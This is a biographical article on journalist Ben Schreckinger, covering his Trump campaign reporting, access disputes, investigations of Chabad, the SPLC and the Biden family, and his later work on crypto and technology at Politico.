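# Ben Schreckinger: from political reporting to writing on technology at Politico

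## Education, first jobs and the 2016 Trump campaign

Ben Schreckinger is an American journalist who covered Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign for Politico, wrote a book on the Biden family, and later wrote for Digital Future Daily, Politico's afternoon newsletter on emerging technology and its politics. Jim VandeHei and John Harris, two former Washington Post journalists, co-founded Politico, a political news site, in 2007.

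Schreckinger comes from Belmont, Massachusetts, and received a BA in classics from Brown University in 2012. The biography on his website, which Grabien's *Ben Schreckinger* reprints, says he graduated magna cum laude and belonged to the honor society Phi Beta Kappa. He was metro editor of the student newspaper, The Brown Daily Herald, in November 2010, when the outgoing editors named their successors. According to the newspaper's *Herald says hello to 121st editorial board, other 2011 leaders* (2010), he and Sydney Ember would both serve as editor-in-chief from January, and he would also be president of the company behind the paper.

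In June 2011 he won the Robert Novak Collegiate Award, that year's first prize for student reporters, and $5,000 from the Institute on Political Journalism, a program of the educational nonprofit The Fund for American Studies (TFAS). According to TFAS's *IPJ Awards $18,500 In Cash Prizes For Outstanding Reporting* (2011), the winning work concerned Brown's decision to handle rape cases internally without telling the police. TFAS's *Award for Excellence in Collegiate Reporting Recipients* lists students from UCLA and Yale in second and third place.

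TFAS wrote of "winning pieces" in the plural, so tying the prize to any single article takes some inference, but *Brown faces dilemma with assault accusations* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2010) fits the description very closely. A federal judge in Rhode Island had just voiced concern that Brown had handled a student's 2006 rape accusation against a fellow student by itself, and the accused man was suing the university over its conduct. The Herald asked two outside groups, one that advocates for victims of sexual assault and one that defends students' rights, whether universities should investigate such cases. Both said the police should do it. The victims' group said administrators lacked training and too often treated sexual misconduct "like an overdue library book". The students' rights group was more worried about the accused, who often got less due process on campus than in court and faced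 a lower standard of proof.

The article also gave the case for the university. Federal rules under Title IX, the law against sex discrimination in education, require universities to act on sexual misconduct. A Brown committee had argued in 1997 that refusing to hear such cases would send "a chilling message", and a duty to call the police might discourage victims from reporting. Even the victims' group took no position on requiring such calls, saying the decision belonged to the victim. The article also acknowledged that in 1996 the Herald had printed on its front page the name and photograph of a student whom Brown had suspended for sexual misconduct. Brown eventually exonerated him and settled his lawsuit. A university vice president told the Herald that in the current case Brown and its officers had "acted appropriately".

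### Fellowships and freelance work

After Brown, Schreckinger started out on an editorial fellowship at Atlantic Media. GroundTruth, a journalism organization that runs reporting fellowships, described how he got it in "How to get into political journalism and do it really well", a 2017 article from its newsletter for early-career journalists. While he was editing the Herald, the paper received an email promoting the fellowship and asking for recommendations. "Yeah, I recommend myself," he recalled answering. The fellowship took him to National Journal, a Washington political magazine, right after graduation.

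In 2013 Schreckinger went to Burma as a GroundTruth fellow to cover the country's transition to democracy. He was on a team that interviewed Aung San Suu Kyi, the former dissident who later led the government, and pressed her on the country's ethnic and religious violence. He also interviewed victims of anti-Muslim riots and worked with Burmese journalists who had faced censorship, while secret police followed the team on motorbikes.

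After Burma he reported from Ireland, where he covered President Obama's visit to a distant cousin, and then lived for a time on freelance work. He wrote for The Boston Globe and Boston Magazine and ghostwrote a consultancy's blog. His publisher's biography, Hachette Book Group's *Ben Schreckinger*, also lists Slate, Newsweek, The Atlantic and the Financial Times. Some of this work was not political. In a January 2014 piece for the Financial Times, for example, he picked out five Dublin coffee bars.

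### The Trump assignment

Politico was Schreckinger's first full-time job after Brown, according to Susan Glasser, who edited the site during the 2016 campaign. In *Susan Glasser*, a September 2019 interview for the PBS documentary series FRONTLINE, she said Politico assigned "perhaps our youngest political reporter, also one of our most talented" to cover Trump and sent him up to New York. He was about 25. Glasser placed the assignment around the time Trump announced his candidacy at Trump Tower on June 16, 2015. GroundTruth dated the start of Schreckinger's coverage to July.

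Glasser's account suggests that a junior reporter got the beat because Politico thought it was minor, though she did not say so outright. She said that nobody in the newsroom saw a future president on the escalator, and that the political press treated the campaign largely "as a joke". Trump had toyed with running a few years earlier but stayed out, and editors expected something similar. Day after day, they saw what they took to be a campaign-killing moment, but the campaign only seemed to gain strength. Glasser said she changed her mind after the first Republican debate, in August 2015. She thought Trump's performance was disqualifying, but his poll numbers rose, and she stopped trusting her instincts about him.

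The editor who recalled this in 2019 knew that Trump had won, which may have made the account more ironic. But Schreckinger had described the start of the assignment in the same way in 2017, telling GroundTruth that he began when the candidate "was still a joke". By March 2016 Trump was the Republican front-runner, and Schreckinger, one of Politico's least experienced political reporters, was covering him.

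### Mar-a-Lago, March 2016

The first access dispute came on March 15, 2016, a primary election night. Trump was due to speak at Mar-a-Lago, his Florida club, at what his campaign called a press conference. The week before, the campaign had threatened to exclude Politico's reporters from its events because it disliked their coverage, according to CNNMoney's *Trump campaign blocks Politico reporter from victory rally* (2016).

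That morning Politico published an article by Schreckinger and colleagues about Corey Lewandowski, Trump's campaign manager. Its sources were more than 20 people who had dealt with him in the campaign or in his previous job at Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group that the Koch brothers backed. The Washington Examiner's *Politico reporter barred from Trump event after unflattering article* (2016) quoted its main allegations, including that Trump's staff and advisers worried about Lewandowski's temper and "heavy-handed leadership", and that some had planned a coup against him the month before. Sources also complained that he was rough with reporters, made sexually suggestive remarks to female journalists and swore at colleagues who challenged him. When the article came out, the campaign was already denying a reporter's accusation that Lewandowski had assaulted her the previous week.

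The same day, the campaign emailed Schreckinger credentials for the evening. Less than ten minutes later, according to The Daily Beast's *Trump Denies Politico Reporter Access*, it withdrew them in a second email without giving a reason. He went to Mar-a-Lago anyway, where staff turned him away at the entrance and escorted him off the property.

The campaign never explained the decision, but in a statement to CNNMoney Trump called Schreckinger "a dishonest, third-rate reporter" and said he hoped that his "failing outlet" would soon be out of business. The Washington Examiner received nearly the same sentence, with "publication" in place of "outlet". Glasser replied that she was "saddened by the personal nature" of the attack on "an excellent reporter". She said that if this was the response to honest and sometimes critical reporting, it would not intimidate Politico.

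Glasser replied on the assumption that the refusal might be retaliation for the Lewandowski article, and another Politico reporter, Edward-Isaac Dovere, tweeted as much that night. CNNMoney also connected the refusal to the previous week's threat, and the two explanations are hard to separate. If Politico was already unwelcome, someone may have issued the credentials by mistake and someone else may have caught the error. If the article was the cause, the reversal within minutes looks like a reaction to seeing Schreckinger's name. In his statement, Trump complained about the reporter and his employer but disputed nothing in the article, which is compatible with either explanation. Lewandowski stood beside Trump at the event, and Trump told him, "Good job, Corey."

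Three weeks later, Brueck (2016) reported in *Half of Politico's Bigwigs Are Leaving This Year* that Politico was about to lose three of its six top executives, including VandeHei. The outlet had been called failing, but it did not go out of business.

Later that month, Schreckinger and Seth Stevenson, a senior writer at Slate, appeared on The Leonard Lopate Show on New York public radio to describe what covering the campaign was like for reporters. The episode was WNYC's *Tom Hiddleston as Hank Williams, Life as a Reporter on the Trump Campaign Trail* (2016). WNYC's *Ben Schreckinger*, the station's index of his appearances, lists their segment as "Violence, Anger and Media-Bashing: The Reality for Reporters on the Trump Beat".

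### San Jose, June 2016

The second dispute took place on June 2, 2016, at a rally in the San Jose Convention Center in California. This time the campaign had refused Schreckinger credentials, so he entered on a general admission ticket.

According to Politico's account, relayed by HuffPost, a campaign staffer saw Schreckinger typing on a laptop outside the press pen, the enclosure for reporters, and asked whether he had press credentials. The staffer consulted his superiors and returned minutes later with a private security officer, who told Schreckinger to leave and walked him out. Schreckinger tweeted that the campaign had removed him for "practicing journalism", CBS News' *Reporter Booted From San Jose Donald Trump Rally* reported. Later that day, an email revoked his credentials for an upcoming event, according to *Presidential campaigns*, a chronology of press disputes by the Reporters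 Committee for Freedom of the Press.

Glasser responded more sharply than she had in March. She accused the campaign of "physically ejecting our reporter from a rally as he typed on his laptop" and called this a violation of a free press's basic right to report. If the aim was to suppress independent coverage, she added, "it will not work". Gawker's *Trump Campaign Ejects Politico Reporter from Rally for Reporting Without Permission* quoted an email from Hope Hicks, Trump's spokeswoman, saying that the campaign was "not aware of the incident or any details pertaining to it" and was "looking into it". HuffPost asked her for comment the next day and got no immediate reply. Washingtonian magazine asked how the inquiry was going and had heard nothing when Beaujon (2016) published *Politico Editor Says Trump's Attempts to Bar Its Reporter "Will Not Work"*.

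Nearly everything known about the encounter therefore comes from Schreckinger, whom the guard escorted out. He wrote Politico's news story himself and referred to himself throughout as "the reporter", which Mediaite's *Politico Reporter Ejected From Trump Rally Files Weird Third-Person Report About It* mocked. The criticism is fair, because readers could not tell that the article's author was also its main witness. HuffPost was not neutral either, since the campaign had also denied its reporters credentials. Some support comes from Schreckinger's colleague Carla Marinucci, a California reporter for Politico, who said that a staffer had approached her in the general admission section and suggested that she was there to "disrupt" the rally. The campaign did not contradict any of this.

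The June removal raises a harder question about access than the March refusal does. As HuffPost explained, a credential spares reporters hours in line and gives them space and an internet connection for filing on deadline, in return for limits on where they can go. A campaign that withholds one can say it is only declining to do a favor. That argument doesn't easily apply to a ticket holder removed for typing in a hall open to the public. The campaign could have argued that its rules confined all working press to the pen, however they got in, but it had refused this reporter a place there, so such a rule would have left him no way to cover the event in person.

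Other reporters also entered Trump's events with the public. For *Covering Trump*, an oral history for the Columbia Journalism Review, Hepworth, Gezari and colleagues (2016) interviewed dozens of journalists about the campaign. Olivia Nuzzi of The Daily Beast said she went in with the public, wore no press badge and kept her head down for fear that staff would throw her out. The campaign revoked The Washington Post's credentials on June 13, eleven days after the San Jose rally. Steven Ginsberg, an editor at the Post, said its banned reporters followed Trump on commercial flights and used the public entrances. Schreckinger's case was one of many, and was unusual mainly because the campaign had enforced the ban inside the hall.

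### Advice to young reporters, and the move to GQ

Schreckinger stayed in political journalism after the election. By the time of the GroundTruth article he was 27 and a staff writer for Politico Magazine in Washington, where he wrote mostly long features. He had also appeared in a Daily Show segment about security training for journalists. He told GroundTruth that Burma had proved more relevant to Washington than he could have imagined. He had learned there to report in a place where people could not take democratic norms for granted, and he saw "more than a whiff of that in Washington right now".

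He also advised beginners to meet as many working reporters as they can, and to worry about doing good work before worrying about where it appears. He admitted that he had been bad at inviting people for coffee and had mostly emailed pitches to editors he didn't know. He warned that assuming political writing needs a special style leads to cliché, and said he had made that mistake himself. His formula for magazine pieces was to open with the most eye-popping anecdote, regardless of when it happened, then explain what the story is about and tell it in chronological order.

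Asked whether reporters write kindly about politicians in the hope of a scoop later, Schreckinger said that it "absolutely happens". He thought the skill was to make sources feel heard and treat them fairly while still serving the reader. He blamed much of the decline in trust in the media on competition, which he thought had made coverage more sensational. That explanation is less flattering to the press than blaming hostile politicians, and a presidential candidate had called Schreckinger himself dishonest. He said some people will call a reporter a liar whatever the reporter writes, so reporters should protect their byline and "only write things that you think are true".

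Schreckinger moved from Politico Magazine to GQ as its Washington correspondent, then returned to Politico as a national political correspondent. Hachette's biography gives this order without dates, but GQ published a piece of his in 2018, and by January 2020 he was reporting for Politico again, on the business dealings of Joe Biden's brother James.

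## Investigations of 2017 and the book on the Biden family

After following a candidate during the 2016 campaign, Schreckinger began writing long investigations for Politico Magazine. Two from 2017, one on the Jewish movement Chabad and the other on the Southern Poverty Law Center, started public arguments. By 2019 he was investigating the business dealings of Joe Biden's relatives, which led to his book *The Bidens* (2021).

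### Chabad, Trump and Putin

On April 9, 2017, the day before Passover, Politico published Schreckinger's "The Happy-Go-Lucky Jewish Group That Connects Trump and Putin". The article was about Chabad-Lubavitch, a Hasidic Orthodox movement that sends married couples around the world to open centers for Jews of any level of observance. Federal investigators were already looking into Russian interference in the 2016 election. Schreckinger wrote that some of "the shortest routes" between Trump and Putin ran through Chabad. The Daily Wire quoted this line in *Politico: Chabad Is Nexus Of Putin-Trump Conspiracy*.

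Half of the article covered Russian political history, and Washington Monthly later quoted that part at length. In Schreckinger's account, Putin set out in 1999 to undermine the Russian Jewish Congress, whose leader, the oligarch Vladimir Gusinsky, was a potential threat to him. Putin enlisted two other oligarchs, Lev Leviev and Roman Abramovich, to create a rival federation, and they chose a Chabad rabbi, Berel Lazar, to lead it. A year later Putin's government arrested Gusinsky and forced him into exile. The Kremlin came to treat Lazar as Russia's chief rabbi, although the Congress already recognized someone else. Leviev and Abramovich became Chabad's biggest patrons worldwide.

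The American half was about weddings, real estate and synagogues. Tamir Sapir, a Soviet-born billionaire, was one of Trump's partners in the Trump SoHo building in New York. In December 2007 Trump hosted the Mar-a-Lago wedding of Sapir's daughter and Rotem Rosen, who ran the American branch of Leviev's holding company. When the couple had a son, Leviev arranged for the circumcision to take place at the grave of Menachem Mendel Schneerson, Chabad's last leader, and Trump attended. A Chabad house in Port Washington, New York, named another Trump SoHo partner, Felix Sater, its man of the year in 2014. Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, had belonged to the Chabad house at Harvard, and in 2015 he bought part of the old New York Times building from Leviev for $295 million.

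Critics disputed few of these facts but objected to the role Schreckinger had given Chabad. The most detailed critique, from the Jewish news agency JTA, ran in The Forward as *3 Things Politico Got Wrong In Tying Chabad To Trump's Russia Scandal*. JTA's writer looked for evidence that Chabad had influenced any of the deals, introduced Trump to a Russian partner or helped Kushner with the campaign, and found none. The writer argued that Trump was at the graveside because he already did business with these people, and that Kushner's support for Chabad went back at least to college. The article compared Chabad to the Al Smith dinner, a Catholic charity event for politicians, where the guests' shared support for Catholic charities doesn't explain their dealings with one another.

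This objection seems right. Chabad is so widespread that rich Jewish donors in Moscow and New York could easily share a connection to it without the movement doing anything. Schreckinger had quoted Rabbi Shmuley Boteach making nearly the same point. Boteach told him that the links were "not surprising", since Chabad is one of the main Jewish organizations, and that the world of New York real estate probably isn't that large either.

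Boteach had broken with Chabad decades earlier, and Schreckinger quoted no representative of the movement or expert on it. This was a serious lapse, and an odd one, because Chabad courts the press. The journalist Yair Rosenberg joked on Twitter that "it took real talent NOT to talk to them". JTA also found errors that such a conversation might have prevented. Schreckinger had called Chabad small and described it as a third way between Orthodoxy and non-observance, when it is an Orthodox movement that welcomes people who are not Orthodox. Still, JTA's writer thought it valuable to know that associates of Trump and Putin both funded Chabad centers.

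The accusation of antisemitism was more serious. The Forward's *Politico Called Anti-Semitic For Accusing Chabad In Trump's Russia Scandal* quoted Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, as saying the article evoked "age old myths about Jews". Tablet (2017) collected similar reactions, including that of Bethany Mandel, who had written in The Federalist that the article resembled the Protocols of the Elders of Zion, a forgery about a Jewish plot to rule the world. In GetReligion's *Politico's attempt to link Trump and Putin via Chabad movement*, a writer who had once done freelance work for Chabad found no "smoking gun" and plenty of mistakes, but thought the article was far more about tarring Trump than about Jews. That addresses the article's motive, but Greenblatt objected to the myths it evoked, and a headline in which a Jewish group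 "connects" two powerful men does evoke them, whatever its author intended.

Politico replaced the lead picture, a silhouette of Chabad Jews, with one of Putin. The Federalist (2017) reported that Politico also changed the header text, within hours and without announcing it. Neither Politico nor Schreckinger appears to have defended the article in public. The new picture suggests that editors accepted some of the criticism of the presentation, but we can't infer from it whether they stood by the argument.

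Martin Longman, Washington Monthly's web editor, took the argument further. He said he did not intend to cast aspersions on Chabad, then traced links from Rosen to Leviev to Putin and concluded that a visit by Kushner and Ivanka Trump to Schneerson's grave, three days before the election, "takes on a different tone". On the evidence he gave, the couple went there to pray for her father's victory.

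### The Southern Poverty Law Center

The Southern Poverty Law Center (SPLC), a civil rights organization in Montgomery, Alabama, became known for suing the Ku Klux Klan. It also publishes lists of hate groups and extremists that reporters rely on heavily. In June 2017 Schreckinger published "Has a Civil Rights Stalwart Lost Its Way?" in Politico Magazine. He asked whether the SPLC was becoming "more of a partisan progressive hit operation than a civil rights watchdog" (quoted in Hot Air's *Politico: Has the SPLC lost its way?*, 2017), and acknowledged that the group had faced this charge for years.

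Conservatives welcomed the article. A conservative blogger whom Schreckinger had interviewed wrote in Legal Insurrection's *Southern Poverty Law Center "extremist" lists used "to silence speech and speakers"* (2017) that the article covered the SPLC's wealth but dealt mostly with its politics and lists. Outside conservative circles, a writer on the blog Why Evolution Is True (2017) who strongly disliked President Trump noted that Schreckinger had also reported the SPLC's victories, and thought the left was only then starting to take the criticisms seriously.

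Schreckinger set out those criticisms on WNYC on September 8, 2017, in On the Media's *The Southern Poverty Law Center*. The SPLC was receiving heavy news coverage because white nationalists had rallied in Charlottesville the month before. That same week, the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative site, had reported that the group held millions of dollars offshore.

Schreckinger first examined the SPLC's labels. Social conservatives had long complained that it listed the Family Research Council, an evangelical lobbying group, as a hate group. More recently it had called Maajid Nawaz and Ayaan Hirsi Ali "anti-Muslim extremists". Both campaign against Islamism, Nawaz is a Muslim, and many people regard them as defenders of human rights. Schreckinger said the description had drawn criticism from across the political spectrum. He added that such labels may lead foundations to cancel grants, and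 that a man who had read about the Family Research Council's designation went to its headquarters and opened fire, wounding a guard.

Schreckinger said the SPLC spent a much smaller share of its income on litigation than the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and had a far larger endowment than groups of similar size. Critics also accused it of adding some facts to its fundraising letters so that it could count part of the cost as education. The SPLC's leaders told him they needed the reserves for lawsuits that might last ten years. He allowed that they "perhaps" had a point, but noted that the ACLU also fights long cases and has a smaller endowment for the scope of its work.

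Schreckinger said the SPLC did "a lot of valuable work" and that the new racist movements needed watching. But he complained that it dominated the field so thoroughly that even people who track extremism professionally lacked a more neutral source and felt they couldn't always take its findings at face value. Asked which problem was worse, he said donors should worry about the finances and journalists about the politics.

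Richard Cohen, the SPLC's president, replied on the same program that the offshore money was in ordinary investment funds, chosen on the advice of a firm that works for many universities and foundations. He said supporters knew about the endowment, which allowed the SPLC to fight a case for 20 years if necessary. He conceded that part of the cost of a fundraising letter might count as education, depending on its contents, and said standard accounting rules governed this. He defended listing the Family Research Council, saying it spread "known lies" about gay people, such as the claim that they are more likely to be pedophiles. He said opposing gay marriage was not enough to get a group listed, and gave the example of Focus on the Family, a very conservative group the SPLC had left off.

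That last point is a good answer to the claim that the SPLC treated all conservatives as bigots. Cohen's more general defense of the list, that nobody disputed 98% of the groups on it, is weaker. The SPLC was then counting nearly 900 groups, so the remaining 2% would be about 18, and the argument was about cases like those. The figure doesn't cover Nawaz and Hirsi Ali, because they are individuals. The host, Bob Garfield, also brought up Ben Carson, a Republican politician whose inclusion had embarrassed the SPLC, and Cohen did not respond to this.

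Schreckinger put the SPLC's endowment well above $100 million and perhaps above $200 million. That estimate was vague and apparently too cautious, as the endowment had passed $470 million by 2018. Cohen expected the SPLC to spend close to $60 million in 2017, and at that rate $470 million would last nearly eight years. The decades of lawsuits ahead of the SPLC made a reserve of that size easier to justify, but its urgent appeals to donors made it harder.

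The SPLC removed its co-founder, Morris Dees, in March 2019 over unspecified allegations of misconduct, according to Encyclopedia of Alabama's *Morris Dees*. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced charges against the organization, alleging that it had funneled more than $3 million to white supremacist and extremist groups, according to OPB's *The SPLC survived firebombs and death threats. Will it survive Trump 2.0?* (2026). Neither event shows whether Schreckinger was right about the lists.

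### "Biden Inc."

After his time at GQ, Schreckinger began reporting on the business dealings of Joe Biden's relatives. The American Spectator's *The Biden Family Business* noted that he called the family "Biden Inc.", and Axios later used the phrase to name his beat.

One episode from this reporting dates from 2006, when Biden was a senator and his family was considering buying an investment firm, Paradigm Global Advisors. According to Politico Magazine, Biden's brother James told executives there that people "all around the world" wanted "to invest in Joe Biden", and Biden's son Beau turned red in the face. The Intercept (2019), a left-wing outlet, retold the story that October, so interest in it was not limited to conservatives. Politico also reported, based on the account of one participant in the conversation, that James had told executives at a healthcare firm that his brother's cancer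 initiative would promote their business. James may have sold the family name through such remarks, but they do not show that Joe Biden did anything for the buyers.

Schreckinger's story of January 28, 2020, drew on public records. According to The Real Deal's *A land deal between Joe Biden's brother and a favored lobbyist is raising eyebrows* (2020), James Biden bought an acre on Water Island, in the U.S. Virgin Islands, for $150,000 in 2005. A year later he sold a third of it for the same price to Scott Green, a lobbyist with ties to Joe Biden. Tax records valued Green's plot at $38,000 in 2006, about a quarter of what he paid, a comparison that PJ Media's *More Biden Corruption Exposed* (2020) repeated.

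Tax assessments can be well below market prices, so that comparison may overstate how high the price was. James Biden's own purchase is a better guide. If the three parts of the acre were worth about the same, he had paid about $50,000 for Green's share the year before, and Green paid him three times that.

What Green got in return is much less clear. According to The Daily Wire, Schreckinger described many details as "unclear", including whether Joe Biden knew about the transactions. The plot stayed vacant. Green had also lent James Biden money, and it was hard to see why James had borrowed from a lobbyist. Afterward Green "continued to lobby" on issues over which Joe Biden had influence, met with Biden's staff and won government contracts connected to programs that Biden supported. If Green was already lobbying Biden before the sale, as "continued" suggests, the sale can't have given him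 access in the first place, though it might have helped him keep it. The Real Deal wrote instead that Green "went on to" lobby Biden regularly, which makes it sound as if he gained access through the sale.

Politico had asked the Biden campaign for comment for weeks. Shortly before publication, a spokesman, Andrew Bates, called the story "an absolute joke". Green did not respond. PJ Media correctly observed that the campaign hadn't denied any wrongdoing, but this proves little, since campaigns often dismiss a story without addressing its details. Still, Bates disputed none of the facts, just as Trump had disputed none when he attacked Schreckinger in 2016. The land sale soon appeared in a list of accusations against the Biden family, which The American Presidency Project has archived. The list includes the price and the lobbyist's closeness to Biden but omits Schreckinger's doubts about what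 Biden knew.

ProPublica found a similar pattern in James Biden's finances. It reported that he had repeatedly turned to his brother's political network for help, and that campaign donors had assisted him when he faced tax liens of more than $1 million. A source close to James and his wife said all their loans were properly secured.

Schreckinger and his Politico colleague Mona Zhang won first place for a magazine column at the 2021 National Headliner Awards, which honored work from 2020. Their winning entry, "The dark side of the cannabis explosion", was a three-part piece on competition, corruption and charges of racism in the legal marijuana business. Michael Kruse, also of Politico, won the prize for magazine political coverage for his profiles of Trump.

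### *The Bidens* and the laptop emails

In November 2020, just after Biden won the presidency, Axios reported that Schreckinger had signed a book deal with Twelve. The hardcover, subtitled "Inside the First Family's Fifty-Year Rise to Power", was due on September 21, 2021, according to Hachette Book Group's *The Bidens* (2021). Twelve is the publisher, and Hachette's page for the paperback of *The Bidens* names no other, but some listings differ. One trade catalog lists Schreckinger's *The Bidens* (2022) under Little, Brown, with Twelve as the imprint, probably because Hachette owns both.

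The book tells Joe Biden's story through his extended family. In an interview that Grabien transcribed, Schreckinger said he was consistently surprised by how many of the relatives' business dealings over the decades had raised questions about "possible conflicts of interest". He wanted to set these dealings beside the family's "sometimes folksy image". A conflict of interest is a weaker charge than corruption because it can exist even if no official does a favor.

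The finding that drew the most attention concerned emails from a laptop said to belong to Biden's son Hunter. The New York Post had begun publishing them in October 2020, but many news organizations doubted that the files were real. When the book came out, Politico reported in a morning newsletter that Schreckinger had corroborated some of the emails, including one from 2015 about a meeting between Joe Biden and an adviser to Burisma, the Ukrainian gas company on whose board Hunter sat.

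Politico also cautioned that, although the cache contained genuine files, it was still possible that "fake material has been slipped in". Schreckinger had confirmed particular messages, so anyone who wanted to rely on a different one still had to check it. A genuine email about a meeting also could not show what anyone had discussed there. But his work made it hard to keep dismissing the whole cache as a forgery. Sacha Sloan, writing in the Brown Political Review in November 2021, thought it had begun "to turn heads" because the confirmation came from a major, reputable news organization. Sloan also said Politico had "slipped" the news into its newsletter, a modest place for it given how fiercely people had argued over the emails a year earlier.

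Bret Stephens, a conservative columnist at The New York Times, called the book "scrupulously reported" in an October 2021 column titled "An Ethically Challenged Presidency" and used it to criticize Biden's ethics in office. Two weeks later, Matt Taibbi asked in a headline in his own newsletter whether the first family was "Corrupt, or Merely Crazy?" Christian Lorentzen reviewed the book in the London Review of Books in January 2022, under the title "The Family Biden". In his reporting on the land sale, Schreckinger documented what James Biden gained but could not show that his brother Joe knew, which leaves open Taibbi's milder possibility that the family was chaotic rather than corrupt.

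## The move to crypto, technology and AI

Six months after *The Bidens* came out, Schreckinger and Sam Sutton, who covered financial services for Politico, were scheduled to question two senators at a Politico event on crypto. The event was set for March 24, 2022, at a Washington hotel, with Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, and Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican. Politico's invitation, *Regulating the Digital Gold Rush* (2022), listed Schreckinger as a national political correspondent, so he seems to have come to crypto as a political reporter.

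By then crypto was a political issue. Politico put the market at $1.8 trillion and described Washington's oversight as still in its infancy. Earlier that month President Biden had signed an executive order for the government to examine the risks and benefits of cryptocurrencies. The Securities and Exchange Commission was stepping up enforcement, and the Treasury was expected to propose a tax on crypto firms to help pay for the $550 billion infrastructure package. Some states, including Lummis's Wyoming, were trying to become crypto hubs. Supporters said crypto gave people more control over their money, while critics said the industry did too little to protect them from cyberattacks and ransomware. Politico planned to ask, among other questions, whether the country needed a new regulator just for crypto.

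Before the senators' session that evening, Michael Sonnenshein, chief executive of the crypto investment firm Grayscale Investments, was scheduled to talk with Heidi Sommer, Politico's vice president for "audience solutions". Her title suggests she works on the business side. Politico called her session an "executive conversation" and the one with Schreckinger and Sutton an "editorial conversation", apparently to separate its journalists' questioning of lawmakers from the interview with an executive.

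### Digital Future Daily

Politico started Digital Future Daily that same spring. In a staff memo published by Talking Biz News, a business journalism site, Politico's global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, called Steve Heuser the newsletter's "architect". Reddy wrote that the newsletter covered "the next wave of technology" and had already widened Politico's coverage of "power and emerging industries". The memo announced Heuser's promotion to global technology editor, a new post in which he would chronicle "the battle for power across the global technology landscape".

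Before taking the job, Heuser had launched The Agenda, a Politico publication that ran packages of articles on subjects such as 5G and cyberwar, and had then edited Politico Magazine, where Schreckinger had published many of his long features. Schreckinger may have come to the newsletter through the magazine, but Reddy named none of the newsletter's writers, and Politico does not appear to have announced a change of beat for him. How often he wrote for Digital Future Daily, and how he shared the work with others, is therefore uncertain.

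The Benton Institute's *Derek Robertson* lists articles by Robertson that help make the case for putting political reporters on technology. In one, he wrote that large language models, quantum technology and virtual worlds had been "decidedly less partisan" than most policy issues, but that this might be changing. In another, about Elon Musk's takeover of Twitter and the turmoil at OpenAI, he argued that individual personalities and fortunes matter far more in Silicon Valley startups than in the rest of corporate America. If he was right, a reporter who had spent years covering the Trump campaign and the Biden family's business dealings had relevant experience.

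Crypto remained part of the newsletter's purpose. Politico had planned its first crypto summit for December 1, 2022, but postponed it until the following year. Its notice, *2022 Crypto Summit* (2022), promised "ongoing deep crypto coverage" and told readers to sign up for Digital Future Daily in the meantime. FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto exchange, had filed for bankruptcy in November 2022, which may explain the delay, though this is only a guess based on the dates.

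The newsletter also covered technology beyond crypto. In early 2023, it ran special editions from CES, the technology industry's annual trade show. Heuser promised staff a "very POLITICO" take on the event in a memo that Talking Biz News also published.

### Bordelon's reporting on AI and effective altruism

Heuser's memo also announced a new beat for Brendan Bordelon, who had spent a year writing Morning Tech, another Politico newsletter. As "Tech Influence reporter", Bordelon would cover how the industry's power players shaped policy and politics and were shaped by them.

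Bordelon, not Schreckinger, wrote Politico's best-known 2023 articles on effective altruism and AI policy. Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to seek the most good per dollar or hour. It is a major funder of AI safety, which is work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control over them. Bordelon discussed his reporting with Steven Overly, host of the podcast POLITICO Tech. Politico said in its summary of the episode that effective altruists were "pouring millions of dollars into Washington" to influence the debate over AI, and that the two men discussed the motives and ethics of one of the movement's biggest players there.

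Bankman-Fried was both a crypto billionaire and a prominent donor to effective altruist causes, so anyone following crypto money in politics would soon have run into effective altruism. That overlap makes it easy to credit Bordelon's work to Schreckinger by mistake, but it is no evidence that Schreckinger shared Bordelon's findings about AI policy or took a side between AI safety advocates and those who want AI developed faster.

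### The 2026 restructuring

Heuser left Politico in a restructuring, according to *Politico global tech editor Heuser among the departures* (Roush, March 5, 2026). He then joined Vox. Roush described him as one of several people leaving but named no one else, so the report contains no information about Schreckinger's position.

Hachette Book Group's undated biography of Schreckinger mentions no technology beat and gives him the same title as Politico's crypto invitation. He may therefore have taken on technology alongside his political work without formally changing jobs. Whether he was still a national political correspondent in 2025 or 2026 is unconfirmed.
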